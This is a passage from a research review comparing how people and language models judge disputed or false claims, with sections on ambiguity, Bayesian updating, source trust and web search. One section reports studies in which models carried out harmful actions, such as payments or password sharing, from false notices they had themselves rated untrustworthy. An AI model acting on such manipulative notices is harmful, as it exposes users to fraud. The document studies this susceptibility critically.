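Annotators also marked the sentences they relied on. Agreement about these sentences was 0.565 among annotators who gave the same verdict, compared with 0.264 among all annotators of the same passage. People who reach different verdicts have therefore often relied on different parts of the text. Some may have resolved an ambiguity without noticing that another reading exists, since vague and underspecified claims caused disagreement even on passages where no annotator had reported any doubt.

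### When an error shows a deficit

If the context settles what a text means, as in the COVID and 300 million dollar examples, a model that gets it wrong has failed to use information it had. But disagreeing with the reference verdict doesn't show that a model reads badly if the context leaves several verdicts defensible, as in the skunk example. A model that answered "supported" there would be in a minority of two out of eight, but the person who also gave that answer had a defensible reason for it.

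A test that demands a single verdict can therefore show a deficit in a model only if context resolves the ambiguity and the model received that context. A person who remembers who said something, and when, may resolve a claim that nobody could resolve from the words alone. Comparing that person with a model that received only the words would measure a difference in the information they had.

For open cases, one way to test a model is to compare the probabilities it gives each verdict with the shares of people who chose that verdict. *AmbiFC* applied this test to DeBERTa, a small language model trained for the task. On passages that at least one annotator had flagged as unclear, the match was 0.642 out of 1 when the model was trained only on clear passages and 0.751 when its training included unclear ones. The gain was largest for unclear references and for the kinds of wording that people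 disagree about most. Part of the model's difficulty therefore came from its training data. That may not apply to a chatbot, which learns from far more varied text.

### Whether models notice a second meaning

In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the before-and-after test that would separate the two sorts of ambiguity. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 pairs of sentences, about a third of them ambiguous. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. University linguistics students or the researchers rewrote each ambiguous sentence once for every meaning that changed the answer.

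One pair of sentences is "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple". Of nine crowdworkers, four saw a contradiction and five thought the first sentence left open whether the second was true. All nine saw a contradiction when the first sentence said that John and Anna were married to each other, and none did when it said that both were married. Across the ambiguous examples, agreement between crowdworkers rose from 0.12 to 0.67 when they judged versions rewritten to remove the ambiguity. Because the rewriting changed little else, this is good evidence that most of the disagreement came from the wording. The rest must have had other causes, such as carelessness or different standards of proof.

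Liu and colleagues then asked language models to write out the different meanings. Crowdworkers judged the results on 50 examples and accepted 32% of those from GPT-4, the best model tested, compared with about 90% of those already in the dataset. The 32% may overstate GPT-4's ability, because a model could pass by adding a phrase that forced the answer without identifying which words were ambiguous.

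The 32% and 90% figures don't quite show the gap between a model and an ordinary reader, because two linguistics students worked independently on most of the human versions and a researcher then combined and corrected them. The crowdworkers only had to recognise meanings that someone else had written. They accepted the real ones 96.7% of the time, but also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which were close paraphrases of the original sentence.

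GPT-4 did poorly at recognition too. It scored 63% when asked to mark statements about possible meanings as true or false, where guessing would have scored 50%. It also contradicted itself in a way that a reader who understood the question wouldn't, whatever the right standard of comparison is. For 76% of the pairs of meanings, it accepted that a sentence might mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second.

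The same researchers tested a small trained classifier on 200 claims that PolitiFact had checked. It flagged 88.8% of the claims whose fact-checks mentioned an ambiguity, but about seven in eight of its flags fell on other claims. Some of those flags were reasonable. One claim said that Donald Trump "even said, on his very first day in office, he would require" schools to allow guns. The first day could be when he said it or when he would require it, and the fact-check hadn't mentioned this. RAGuard also takes its claims from PolitiFact, so some of them may have two meanings but only one verdict.

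GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are best treated as a record of what models could do in 2023. Researchers have since addressed this question more often by argument than by retesting. Jayaweera and Dorr wrote in 2025 that models were still less accurate than people at detecting ambiguity, but their evidence was the 2023 study. They also pointed out that researchers had no established way to tell whether annotators disagreed because the text was ambiguous, because the guidelines were unclear, or because of their own habits. Most systems therefore learned to predict disagreement without identifying its cause.

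### Claims that nobody can verify yet

More recent models have been given a related test, with claims that the evidence hasn't yet settled. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 4,392 claims about them. They gave 18 models three versions of the evidence for each claim, ending three days before the event made headlines, on the day, and three days afterwards. The models could judge a claim "real", "fake" or "ambiguous". "Ambiguous" means roughly the same as "not enough evidence" in AVeriTeC, and doesn't indicate whether the wording has two meanings.

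In the relevant part of the test, the correct verdict depends on the evidence available at the time, so a true claim counts as "ambiguous" until enough evidence for it has appeared. Three days before the headlines, 3,698 of the claims were ambiguous, compared with 1,489 three days after. This is a much better test than a few printed errors because the claim stays the same while the evidence changes.

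Accuracy on the early evidence varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, gave the correct verdict on 80.7% of claims. It must have recognised at least 77% of the unverifiable claims, even if it judged every verifiable one correctly. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, was correct on only 23.7%, so it can have recognised at most 28% of the unverifiable ones. With the later evidence it was correct on 69.4%, so its main problem was giving a firm verdict too early.

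Accuracy alone overrates models that often answer "ambiguous", though. A program that gave that answer every time would score 84.2% on the early evidence, more than any of the models. Xu and colleagues therefore also report a score that gives the three verdicts equal weight. On that measure, the program would get about 30 out of 100, while Llama 3.3 got 33.5 and GPT-5.2 got 64.2, the best result. GPT-5.2 was clearly doing more than defaulting to "ambiguous", but its score was still far from perfect.

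The researchers also measure a "reasoning gap". They give a model the early evidence and score its answers in two ways, first counting "ambiguous" as the right answer to an unsettled claim, then counting the final truth as right. The gap is the first accuracy minus the second. They read a large gap as a sign that the model recognises uncertainty. The largest was 38 points, for a small Llama model that was right about only half of the claims when given the later evidence. The program that always answers "ambiguous" would have a gap of about 51 points, so this measure can't distinguish good judgment from habitual caution.

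The evidence was thin because Xu and colleagues kept only page titles, source names and publication times, to respect copyright. Experts might disagree about whether a headline settles a claim. Some claims would stay unresolved no matter how much evidence appeared. One was that China had delayed a spacecraft docking by 45 minutes to coincide with prime-time television news. Reporters could confirm the delay but could hardly confirm the motive. A model might learn to answer "ambiguous" whenever a claim alleges a hidden motive, which would work here without comparing the claim with the evidence.

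The researchers set the correct verdicts themselves, after at least three rounds of review, and did not test a separate group of people. The results show that some models from late 2025 could often tell when a claim was still unsettled, but they don't show whether ordinary readers would have done better.

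## How people and models weigh a document against what they already believe

A reader who understands a document still has to decide how far it should change their mind. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the answer for a perfectly consistent reader:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds, which statisticians call the prior, express what the reader believed before seeing the document. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the document if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

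Suppose a Harwick resident thinks there is a 10% chance that the council plans to close the library, which is odds of 1 to 9. The resident then reads a post saying that the council does. If such a post is 20 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 20 to 9, and the resident should now give the claim a 69% chance.

That calculation takes the post's author on trust. Suppose the resident thinks there is only a 30% chance that the author is reliable. A reliable author would assert the closure with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.045 if it were false, which keeps the ratio at 20. An unreliable author would assert it half the time, true or not. The overall probability of the assertion is then:

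- if the claim is true, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62
- if the claim is false, 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.3635

The likelihood ratio drops from 20 to about 1.7, so the resident should consider the closure only about 16% likely. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of trust.

| Chance that the author is reliable | Likelihood ratio | Belief after reading |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 16% |
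| 60% | 3.3 | 27% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 51% |
| 100% | 20 | 69% |

More impressive content can't make up for serious doubt about the source. If the resident thinks there is a 30% chance that the author is reliable, the post can raise their confidence in the claim to only 17%, even if a reliable author never makes mistakes. Reading the post should also lower the resident's trust in the author, from 30% to about 10%, because a reliable author would seldom assert something so improbable.

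Two careful readers can give different verdicts after reading the same post because they started with different beliefs or trust the author to different degrees.

### Whether models' confidence follows the rule

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o against three consequences of Bayes' rule. Supporting evidence should raise confidence, contrary evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should not change it. They attached different kinds of passages to questions and asked the models to state how confident they were in their answers.

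Supporting passages raised confidence, but irrelevant ones lowered it. On science questions, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71 when it received a passage meant for a different question, and its accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. Contrary passages had inconsistent effects. When GPT-3.5 received wrong explanations for arithmetic problems, its confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

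The arithmetic result is alarming for anyone who relies on the model's stated confidence, but it may not violate Bayes' rule. The models reported confidence in whatever answer they gave, and GPT-3.5 had probably switched to the answer in the wrong explanation, so its confidence in the right answer may well have fallen. A cleaner test would compare the probability the model states for one fixed claim before and after it reads the document.

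Kim and colleagues also varied the apparent quality of passages that contained the correct answer. Both models stated higher confidence when a passage cited a reputable source than when it cited an anonymous post, so they took some account of reliability. Their accuracy did not always improve with their confidence.

### Features that make a text convincing

Earlier studies found that people judging websites look for signs of credibility such as references and a neutral tone. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested whether the language models of the time responded to the same signs. Their dataset, ConflictingQA, pairs contentious yes/no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with paragraphs from real web pages. The researchers gave a model one paragraph for each side and counted how often its answer agreed with each.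 They tested every paragraph against at least five from the opposing side, in both orders, then edited some paragraphs and repeated the test.

A paragraph won more often when it opened with a sentence stating that the text was about the question. Scientific references and a more objective tone made no difference or made it win less often.

Looking for relevance is sensible, since a paragraph that addresses the question usually has more bearing on the answer. But the added opening sentence contained no evidence, so a consistent reader would have ignored it. The models' response to it is the study's most telling result, although it comes from older models such as LLaMA-2 and the first Claude Instant. GPT-4 already seemed to depend less on relevance. Among the unedited paragraphs, those more similar to the question tended to win with every model except GPT-4.

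The contrast with people is less certain because it relies on earlier studies in which people judged different material. Those people could often see a site's design, while the models received plain text without a web address or date. Wan, Wallace and Klein also told the models to use only the supplied text, to keep their prior beliefs out of the answer. The experiment therefore shows which wording leads a model to favor one of two opposing texts, but not how the model would weigh either text against its own knowledge.

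Recent models still seem to favour texts that stay close to the topic. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, in which one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, played the poster and judged each reply separately.

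The models' judgments matched the posters' on 54% to 59% of replies, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer replies and replies with links were more often persuasive to both people and models. Assertive wording and new material also helped persuade the posters, while replies that shared more vocabulary with the original post did better with the models.

GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each disagreed with the posters roughly 45% of the time, but GLM-4.7 judged about a third of the replies persuasive and Gemini about 80%. All eight models became harder to persuade when the researchers asked them to judge as outside observers, so how easily a model is persuaded depends partly on the role the prompt gives it.

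These scores measure how closely models resemble people, not whether the models are right. If a poster gives in to a bad argument, a model that resists it loses a point. Each label also records one person's reaction, and a second person answering as the poster might not have predicted it any better than the models did.

### Whose word counts

A label naming the source of a claim can change a model's answer even when no argument comes with it. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes/no questions and told them that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The group was right half the time, whatever its label.

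When models answered questions about a passage they could read, they gave a wrong answer attributed to nine experts 36.5% of the time, and one attributed to nine other language models 16.0% of the time. Friends had about as much influence as language models. The models got roughly 11% of these questions wrong without any group, so the language-model label added only about five percentage points of error, and the expert label about 25.

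The researchers also tested cases where one person disagreed with one language model. The four models rarely changed their original answer. When an expert disagreed with a language model, 91% of the changes on passage questions were to the expert's answer, but when a friend did, only 40% were to the friend's answer.

Deferring to experts is often right. Suppose nine experts are each correct 80% of the time and err independently. They would be more than 260,000 times as likely to all say "yes" if the answer were yes than if it were no. Real experts often rely on the same sources, so the true ratio is much smaller, as it is for nine posts that repeat one rumour. The models had no information showing that these experts were right only half the time. Still, following the experts to a wrong answer is less reasonable when the models also have the passage that settles the question.

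Psychologists have long found that people give experts extra weight, as the models did. But Bajaj and Tiganj had no human participants, so their experiment can't show whether people or models defer more to experts.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) compares language models' judgments with people's. In an earlier experiment, people in 24 countries rated the credibility of obscure, meaningless statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual guru. In the sample Guan used, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.34 for the scientist and 3.69 for the guru. Guan asked six models to rate the same statements, first as themselves and then in the role of a participant. The models rated the guru as more credible in ten of the twelve comparisons and rated the two speakers about equally in the other two.

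When Guan wrote similar statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models' preference mostly switched to the scientist, largely because the guru's ratings fell. The models seem to have rated statements by how well the speaker suited the subject, while people gave the scientist more credit even for New Age language. Since all the statements were meaningless, neither response is correct.

Guan also tested how far a good record on one subject carries over to others. In an invented village, one forecaster had been right about the river in 18 weeks out of 20, and another had been right in 10. Five of the six models scored a natural explanation for an event, such as conditions in the goat pens causing a fever, 18 to 30 points higher out of 100 when the better forecaster endorsed it. For spiritual explanations of the same events, the difference was less than six points.

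A smaller shift can reflect a lower starting belief rather than less trust. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a 50% belief by 17 points but a 5% belief by less than five, and the models initially gave spiritual explanations 7 or less out of 100. Guan therefore repeated the test with the models answering as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist, which raised the starting figures to between 26 and 63. The gap remained in four of the five models, so they do seem to judge a source's reliability separately for each subject.

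How much a model relies on a text can also depend on where the text appears in a conversation. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) studied instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*. They took multiple-choice questions that a model could answer correctly by itself and added a false paragraph, either in the user's part of the conversation or in the assistant's earlier reply. They then counted how often the model switched from the correct answer to the one the false paragraph supported.

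Before instruction tuning, all four open models flipped most often when the paragraph was in the assistant's reply, but after tuning, three of them flipped most often when the user supplied it. Moving the paragraph from the question into a separate user message raised the flip rate by five to eight percentage points for most of the six tuned models in the study, and by about 22 points for one small Mistral model.

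Moving the same text into its own message provides no evidence about whether it is true, so the extra flips are hard to defend, even if a model might reasonably assume that a user vouches for a document they supply. The change in ranking shows that tuning shifted the models' trust towards the user, but doesn't by itself show that they became easier to mislead overall. A simple warning about misinformation reduced flips in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but made no significant difference to the open models.

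### Credible evidence for false claims

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly models believe false claims when the evidence for them looks sound. Its benchmark, MisBelief, has 4,800 instances in eight subject areas, divided equally into easy, medium and hard. Language models wrote supporting evidence for each false claim and revised it until it seemed credible. The tested models then rated their belief in the claim from 1 to 5. GPT-5's average scores were as follows.

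| Difficulty | Claim alone | With first-draft evidence | With revised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.19 | 1.26 | 2.86 |
| Medium | 1.70 | 1.61 | 3.65 |
| Hard | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |

The first drafts of the evidence hardly changed GPT-5's scores and slightly lowered them on the harder claims, so the model didn't accept everything in its prompt. The revised evidence raised its scores by up to two points. Its average stayed just below the midpoint of the scale on the easy claims and ended close to 4 on the hard ones.

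Wan, Wu and colleagues report that scores rose by 93% on average across the models. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, so a score of 2 doesn't express twice as much belief as a score of 1. The rise in points is a better guide, and it weakens their argument that larger models can be easier to mislead. They based that argument on the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which ended with higher scores than the 32-billion version. But the larger model had also started higher, and its scores rose by 1.3 to 1.5 points, compared with about 1.8 for the smaller one.

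Their claim that reasoning makes models more vulnerable is also based on a single model, Qwen-turbo. Its scores with the revised evidence were 23% higher with its reasoning mode on than with it off. That is a reason for concern about Qwen-turbo, but it is little evidence about reasoning models in general, which coped better than others with the wrong documents in *IRB*.

Experts also rated the credibility of MisBelief's evidence at 3.79 out of 5 on average, which suggests that it might have persuaded many people as well. But the experts weren't a comparison group, because they didn't report their own belief in the claims before and after reading the evidence.

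A model's credibility rating also doesn't reliably predict what it will do. In the MisBelief study, the evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's answers to requests for advice, sometimes from cautious to risky. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models false notices asking for payments, passwords or changes of plan, and had them rate each notice's credibility. When a simulated user then asked for the action, the models carried it out for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy, depending on the model. Without the rating step, harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average, so asking a model what it believes can make it more careful.

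### When changing one's mind is reasonable

Some of the changes in belief in these experiments may be reasonable. People learn much of what they know from sources they can't check. A model can learn about events after its training only from such sources, so it would be useless for recent news if they never changed its answers. A reader with no other information should believe a claim more after seeing credible evidence for it, provided that such evidence accompanies true claims more often than false ones.

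How much a credible-looking report should change a reader's belief in a claim depends on how often false claims come with such reports. If 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones do, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a 10% belief should rise to 18%. If false claims come with them just as often as true ones, the belief should stay at 10%. The reader can't tell from a single document which case applies. All of MisBelief's evidence was fabricated, but a reader used to honest reports would have had good reason to change their beliefs a lot.

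This defence works best for MisBelief's hard claims, which stay close to real news stories and are difficult to refute without precise information. It works less well for the easy claims, which the researchers designed to contradict facts that models already know. GPT-5 firmly rejected those claims when it saw them alone. If the five-point scale ran evenly from 0% to 100%, GPT-5's average belief would have risen from about 5% to 46%, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 17. In the Harwick example, a ratio that high would require almost complete trust in the author. The conversion is rough, since the scale may not correspond to probability and the average hides differences between claims. Even so, GPT-5 seems to have given unverified evidence too much weight relative to what it already knew.

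Some harmful flips are also reasonable. A model that is 60% sure of its answer should switch if it sees a document that is more than 1.5 times as likely to appear if the answer is wrong as if it is right. Han and colleagues counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly, but a model can pick the right answer from a short list without being confident in it. A high harmful-flip rate is bad for users whatever the cause, but it shows poor judgment only if the model had reason to resist, such as firm knowledge, a visible flaw in the document or a warning. RAGuard's prompt did contain a warning, so the models it tested had more reason to resist.

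MisBelief contains only false claims, so it can't show whether a model that changes its beliefs too much in response to fabricated evidence would change them more for genuine evidence, as it should. Kanaan and colleagues paired each false notice with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. A warning cut harmful actions by Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash from 29% to 7%, but it also cut legitimate ones from 89% to 48%, a drop that a test with only false notices would have missed.

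### Where people and models look for evidence

The choice of sources also matters when a reader can search instead of relying on one document. In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) compared the websites that models cited with those chosen for similar work by volunteers who write Community Notes, corrections that appear under posts on the social network X. The researchers turned posts and their notes into 15,992 claims in five languages, took the reference verdicts from the notes, and tested three models with web access on the most recent claims.

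Scores in the table are out of 100 and give true and false claims equal weight. Overlap runs from 0 to 1 and measures the extent to which a model's sources came from the same websites as the note's sources.

| Model | Score without search | Score with search | Overlap with the note's sources | Overlap when given the note's links | Change in score when given the links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 71.6 | 83.8 | 0.62 | 0.94 | +2.0 |
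| GPT-5 nano | 54.8 | 75.6 | 0.13 | 0.56 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.0 | 78.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.7 |

Searching helped all three models far more than the notes' links did. Singh and colleagues note that the two models whose sources moved closer to the volunteers' were also the two that improved, and conclude that the closer match caused the improvement. Three models are too few to establish that, and Gemini scored higher than GPT-5 nano even though its sources overlapped least with the volunteers'.

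The overlap figures also reflect how each model cites its sources. Grok listed about 22 pages per claim and GPT-5 nano only one, so Grok had many more chances to match a note. Gemini listed many Google search pages, which may have hidden the websites it actually used.

The links came from the same notes as the reference verdicts, so they gave the models the evidence behind those verdicts. The models still gained at most two points, which suggests that finding the volunteers' sources was not the main obstacle, at least for claims the models could already research on the open web.

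The volunteers' choices aren't a neutral standard either. A note becomes public only after contributors with differing views rate it helpful, so its writer has a reason to cite sources that readers on both sides will accept. A model can check a claim without such ratings, and might reach the same verdict from a page that no volunteer would cite.

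## Where people are misled too, and where models do better

Searching for evidence can mislead people as well as models. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments conducted in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. Participants read popular news articles and rated each article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as something they could not determine. In all five experiments, people who searched online first were more likely to believe the false articles.

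### What happened when people searched

The instructions asked participants to type keywords into a search engine or a trusted website and find evidence from a source other than the article's author. They were to use the best evidence they could find or, if no source they trusted covered the claim, the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". That last instruction may have led some people to poor pages, but the researchers found similar effects in an extra experiment with different wording.

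Few fact-checks existed because most of the articles were only a day or two old, so the researchers paid professional fact-checkers to judge them and took the most common answer as the reference verdict.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change in share of false articles rated true | Change in share of true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People who searched against people who didn't | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
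| 2 | The same people before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points |
| 3 | As in 2, but months after publication | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4 | As in 2, with articles about Covid-19 | +6.7 points | +3.0 points |
| 5 | As in 1, with a Google search required | +10.7 points | +15.0 points |

The 5.7-point rise in the first experiment was a relative increase of 19%, from about 30% of ratings to about 36%. The relative increases in the next three experiments were 22%, 18% and 20%. All five increases for false articles were statistically significant, but the increases for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 were not.

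Experiment 2 comes closest to counting harmful and helpful changes of answer. Of the people who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true" after searching. Of those who had wrongly rated it true, 5.8% changed to "false or misleading". Some people might have changed their answers on a second look anyway, and the experiment had no group that reconsidered without searching. Experiments 1 and 5 don't have this problem because they compared separate groups.

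Searching mainly made people more likely to believe the articles they had read, true or false, and did not reliably help them tell the two apart. The last column of the table shows that belief in true articles rose slightly more than belief in false ones in experiments 1 and 5, but less in the other three. This complicates the usual reading of these results, that searching makes people worse at spotting falsehoods. The rise was especially large for true articles from low-quality outlets. In experiment 5 it was 23 points, compared with 9 points for true articles from mainstream outlets, which many people already believed, leaving less room for belief to rise.

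The reference verdicts were also uncertain. Agreement among the fact-checkers, corrected for chance, was only 0.42, and searching had a weaker effect on the articles they most agreed were false. When the researchers kept only false articles whose verdict would stand even if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect stayed in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they rechecked. Some of the people counted as misled had therefore accepted an article that professionals disagreed about.

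### Poor search results

In experiment 5, a browser extension recorded the first ten Google results that participants saw. The researchers rated the news sites in those results using NewsGuard, a service whose journalists score outlets for reliability. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% when they searched about a true one.

The rise in belief was concentrated among people who got poor search results. When at least a tenth of the links came from unreliable sites, participants were clearly more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. When every rated source was very reliable, they were no more likely to believe it. Aslett and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the bad results caused the belief, because nobody assigned the results at random. People with weaker digital skills were more likely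 to see unreliable sites, and they might have been easier to persuade whatever they saw.

The words people typed strongly affected what they found. About 9% of searches about false articles consisted of the article's exact headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of that gap came from searches finding the original article again, but excluding it still left figures of 57% and 18%. For a false article that warned of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches using that phrase returned at least one unreliable site, while searches that included "famine" without "engineered" before it returned none. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so the sites that used it dominated the results.

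Plain RAG can be misled in the same way, because its search also favours pages that repeat the claim. A person can notice this and search again with different words, but a simple RAG system searches only once.

It is harder to compare how much bad evidence harms people and models. In RAGuard's misleading condition, every document had led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. In experiment 5, most people searching about a false article saw no unreliable site among the first ten results. They had also just read the whole article, while RAGuard's models started from a single claim. The gap between the 10.7 points here and Claude 3.5's loss of 38.5 points therefore doesn't show that people resist bad evidence better. A fair comparison would give people and models the same pages.

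Research suggests that models share people's underlying difficulty. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models in 670,000 trials and found that a source's popularity changed their beliefs more than its reliability did, though both effects were small. Outside evidence worked best when the model's initial belief was already correct. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) compared models working from memory, with built-in web search and with evidence selected for them. Reliable results depended on the selected evidence, even for models that could reason and search.

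Searching doesn't always increase belief in falsehoods. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then looked for information online. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9, on what appears to be a five-point scale. They had doubted the videos from the start, so they may have searched for reasons to reject them. The average could also have fallen even if a few people became convinced, which a count of "true" ratings would show.

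### How well people tell true news from false

People can tell true news from false fairly well without a search engine. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles reporting experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations (95% interval 1.01 to 1.22), a large effect, and the difference was positive in 298 of the 303 comparisons.

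When people erred, they leaned slightly towards disbelief. Their ratings of true news were further from the ideal than their ratings of false news, by 0.32 standard deviations (0.24 to 0.39). Individuals varied a good deal, however. Among about 42,000 participants whose individual answers were available, 80% rated true news as more accurate than false news, and 59% were more sceptical of true news than gullible about false news. Judging by the preview, RAGuard's misleading posts also mostly encourage people to disbelieve true claims.

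But the false stories in these experiments mostly came from fact-checking websites, which choose what to check and may favour claims that are easy to prove wrong. In three of the papers, people rated headlines taken directly from news outlets, soon after they were published. The 10,170 participants, all in the United States, showed less discernment than the average and leaned towards belief. Aslett and colleagues also used newly published articles. So the choice of news can affect both how many errors people make and whether they lean towards belief or disbelief. People's scores on old, thoroughly debunked stories are probably a poor guide to how they judge new ones.

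Models can pass the same kind of test. Kanaan and colleagues had three small or older models rate the credibility of real news and of false claims that fact-checkers had examined. All three rated the real news higher on every topic, by about 2.1 to 2.4 points overall. Removing items with obvious traces of fact-checking, such as "Says X claims", barely changed the gap. These gaps are in rating points and the human figure of 1.12 is in standard deviations, so they can't be compared. Some of the false claims may also have been in the models' training data.

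### Students and models on scientific claims

*Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, by Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues, directly compares 23 American college students with five models on claims from a new dataset, MSVEC2. The dataset contains 138 scientific claims from fact-checking websites and science news, each paired with the abstract of a research paper. In the first task, students and models judged whether a claim was true from the claim alone. In the second, they read the abstract and decided whether it supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information.

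Each student judged 70 claims over five sessions and was not allowed to look anything up. The models judged 123 claims, because the researchers kept 15 as worked examples. The table below gives F1 scores for the second task. An F1 score combines the share of a category's cases that a reader found with how often the reader was right to choose that category. The models had no worked examples in either task.

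| Reader | Claim alone (accuracy) | Abstract supports (F1) | Abstract refutes (F1) | Too little information (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

Every model beat the students when only the claim was available. When everyone had an abstract to read, GPT-4 beat the students in all three categories, while most other models were ahead in some and behind in others. GPT-3.5 was behind in all three, even though it had led the students by 14 points with the claim alone.

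Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning helped most of the models. With one such example for each answer, GPT-4o reached 0.80, 0.74 and 0.82. The students had watched a five-minute video with sample questions, so it isn't obvious whether it is fairer to compare them with a model given examples or one without.

The published figures for the first task contain a discrepancy. Curtis and colleagues state that 53.6% of the claims are true. The students recognised 72% of the true claims and 69% of the false ones, so they wrongly accepted 31% of the false ones. Of the claims they called true, 59% were true. If *t* is the share of true claims among those scored, these figures must satisfy:

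0.59 = 0.72*t* / (0.72*t* + 0.31(1 − *t*))

The solution is about 0.38, well short of 0.536. With 53.6% true claims, the 59% should have been 73%.

An unusual selection of 70 claims might explain the students' results, but not the models'. The same calculation gives about 28% true claims for GPT-4 and between 39% and 48% for the other four models. All five were supposed to judge the same 123 claims, so the share should be identical. Even if all 15 reserved claims had been true, 48% of the remainder would still be true. The scoring or the table probably contains a mistake.

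The mistake may not affect the ranking. If the shares of true and false claims that each reader recognised are right, the students would be 71% accurate on a set with 53.6% true claims, and the models between 79% and 90%. The raw answers would show whether those shares are right. The same results can also help separate knowledge from a tendency to answer "true" or "false".

The students were not an ideal match for the material, since about 70% of them studied engineering and 44% of the claims were about health. The models may also have seen the fact-checks in training, in which case the first task would have tested memory as much as scientific judgment. Still, the results show that ordinary educated readers have no general advantage over models, even models that are now old.

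### A human panel that narrowly led

*Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 with students at the University of Bristol. Both groups judged whether social media posts were misinformation, then answered questions on topics such as the writer's intent and how readers would react.

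According to the paper's abstract, a panel of 18 annotators was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model. But in the paper's comparison of prompts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.1% when it reasoned step by step, which would put it ahead of the panel.

Neither score is impressive. The models' percentages fit a test of 61 posts, of which 44 (72.1%) were misinformation, although the paper gives the share as 88%. Labelling every post "misinformation" would therefore have matched GPT-4 Turbo's best result and beaten the panel. In the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo recognised only 5 of the 17 factual posts. Judging by its published scores, the panel recognised roughly a fifth of them. GPT-3.5 was less accurate overall than either, but it recognised 12 of the 17 and was arguably better at telling the two kinds of post apart.

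The choice of panel also favoured the people. Wojtczak and colleagues started with 25 annotators and kept 18, partly based on how well their answers matched the labels later used to score the panel. When the researchers sorted the annotators' responses into three clusters, accuracy ranged from 39% to 71%.

The human lead looks much bigger on the questions about intent and perception, where GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the panel 23.8% of the time and individual panel members agreed with it about 60% of the time. No fact-checker can supply the correct answers to such questions, so the panel's view served as the reference. A model can therefore lose points for a different but defensible answer about whether a post was sarcastic. On questions about a reader's emotional reaction, it's not clear what a correct answer from a model would be. The gap shows that GPT-4 Turbo predicted these annotators' views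 poorly, which could matter for moderating posts, but it doesn't show that the annotators understood the writers correctly.

### What separates the tasks

Recalled knowledge is the most plausible explanation for the models' lead on MSVEC2's claims, because most of that lead disappeared when both students and models could read an abstract. This is still conjecture, since the two tasks had different questions and were scored differently, and nobody varied what the students or models knew.

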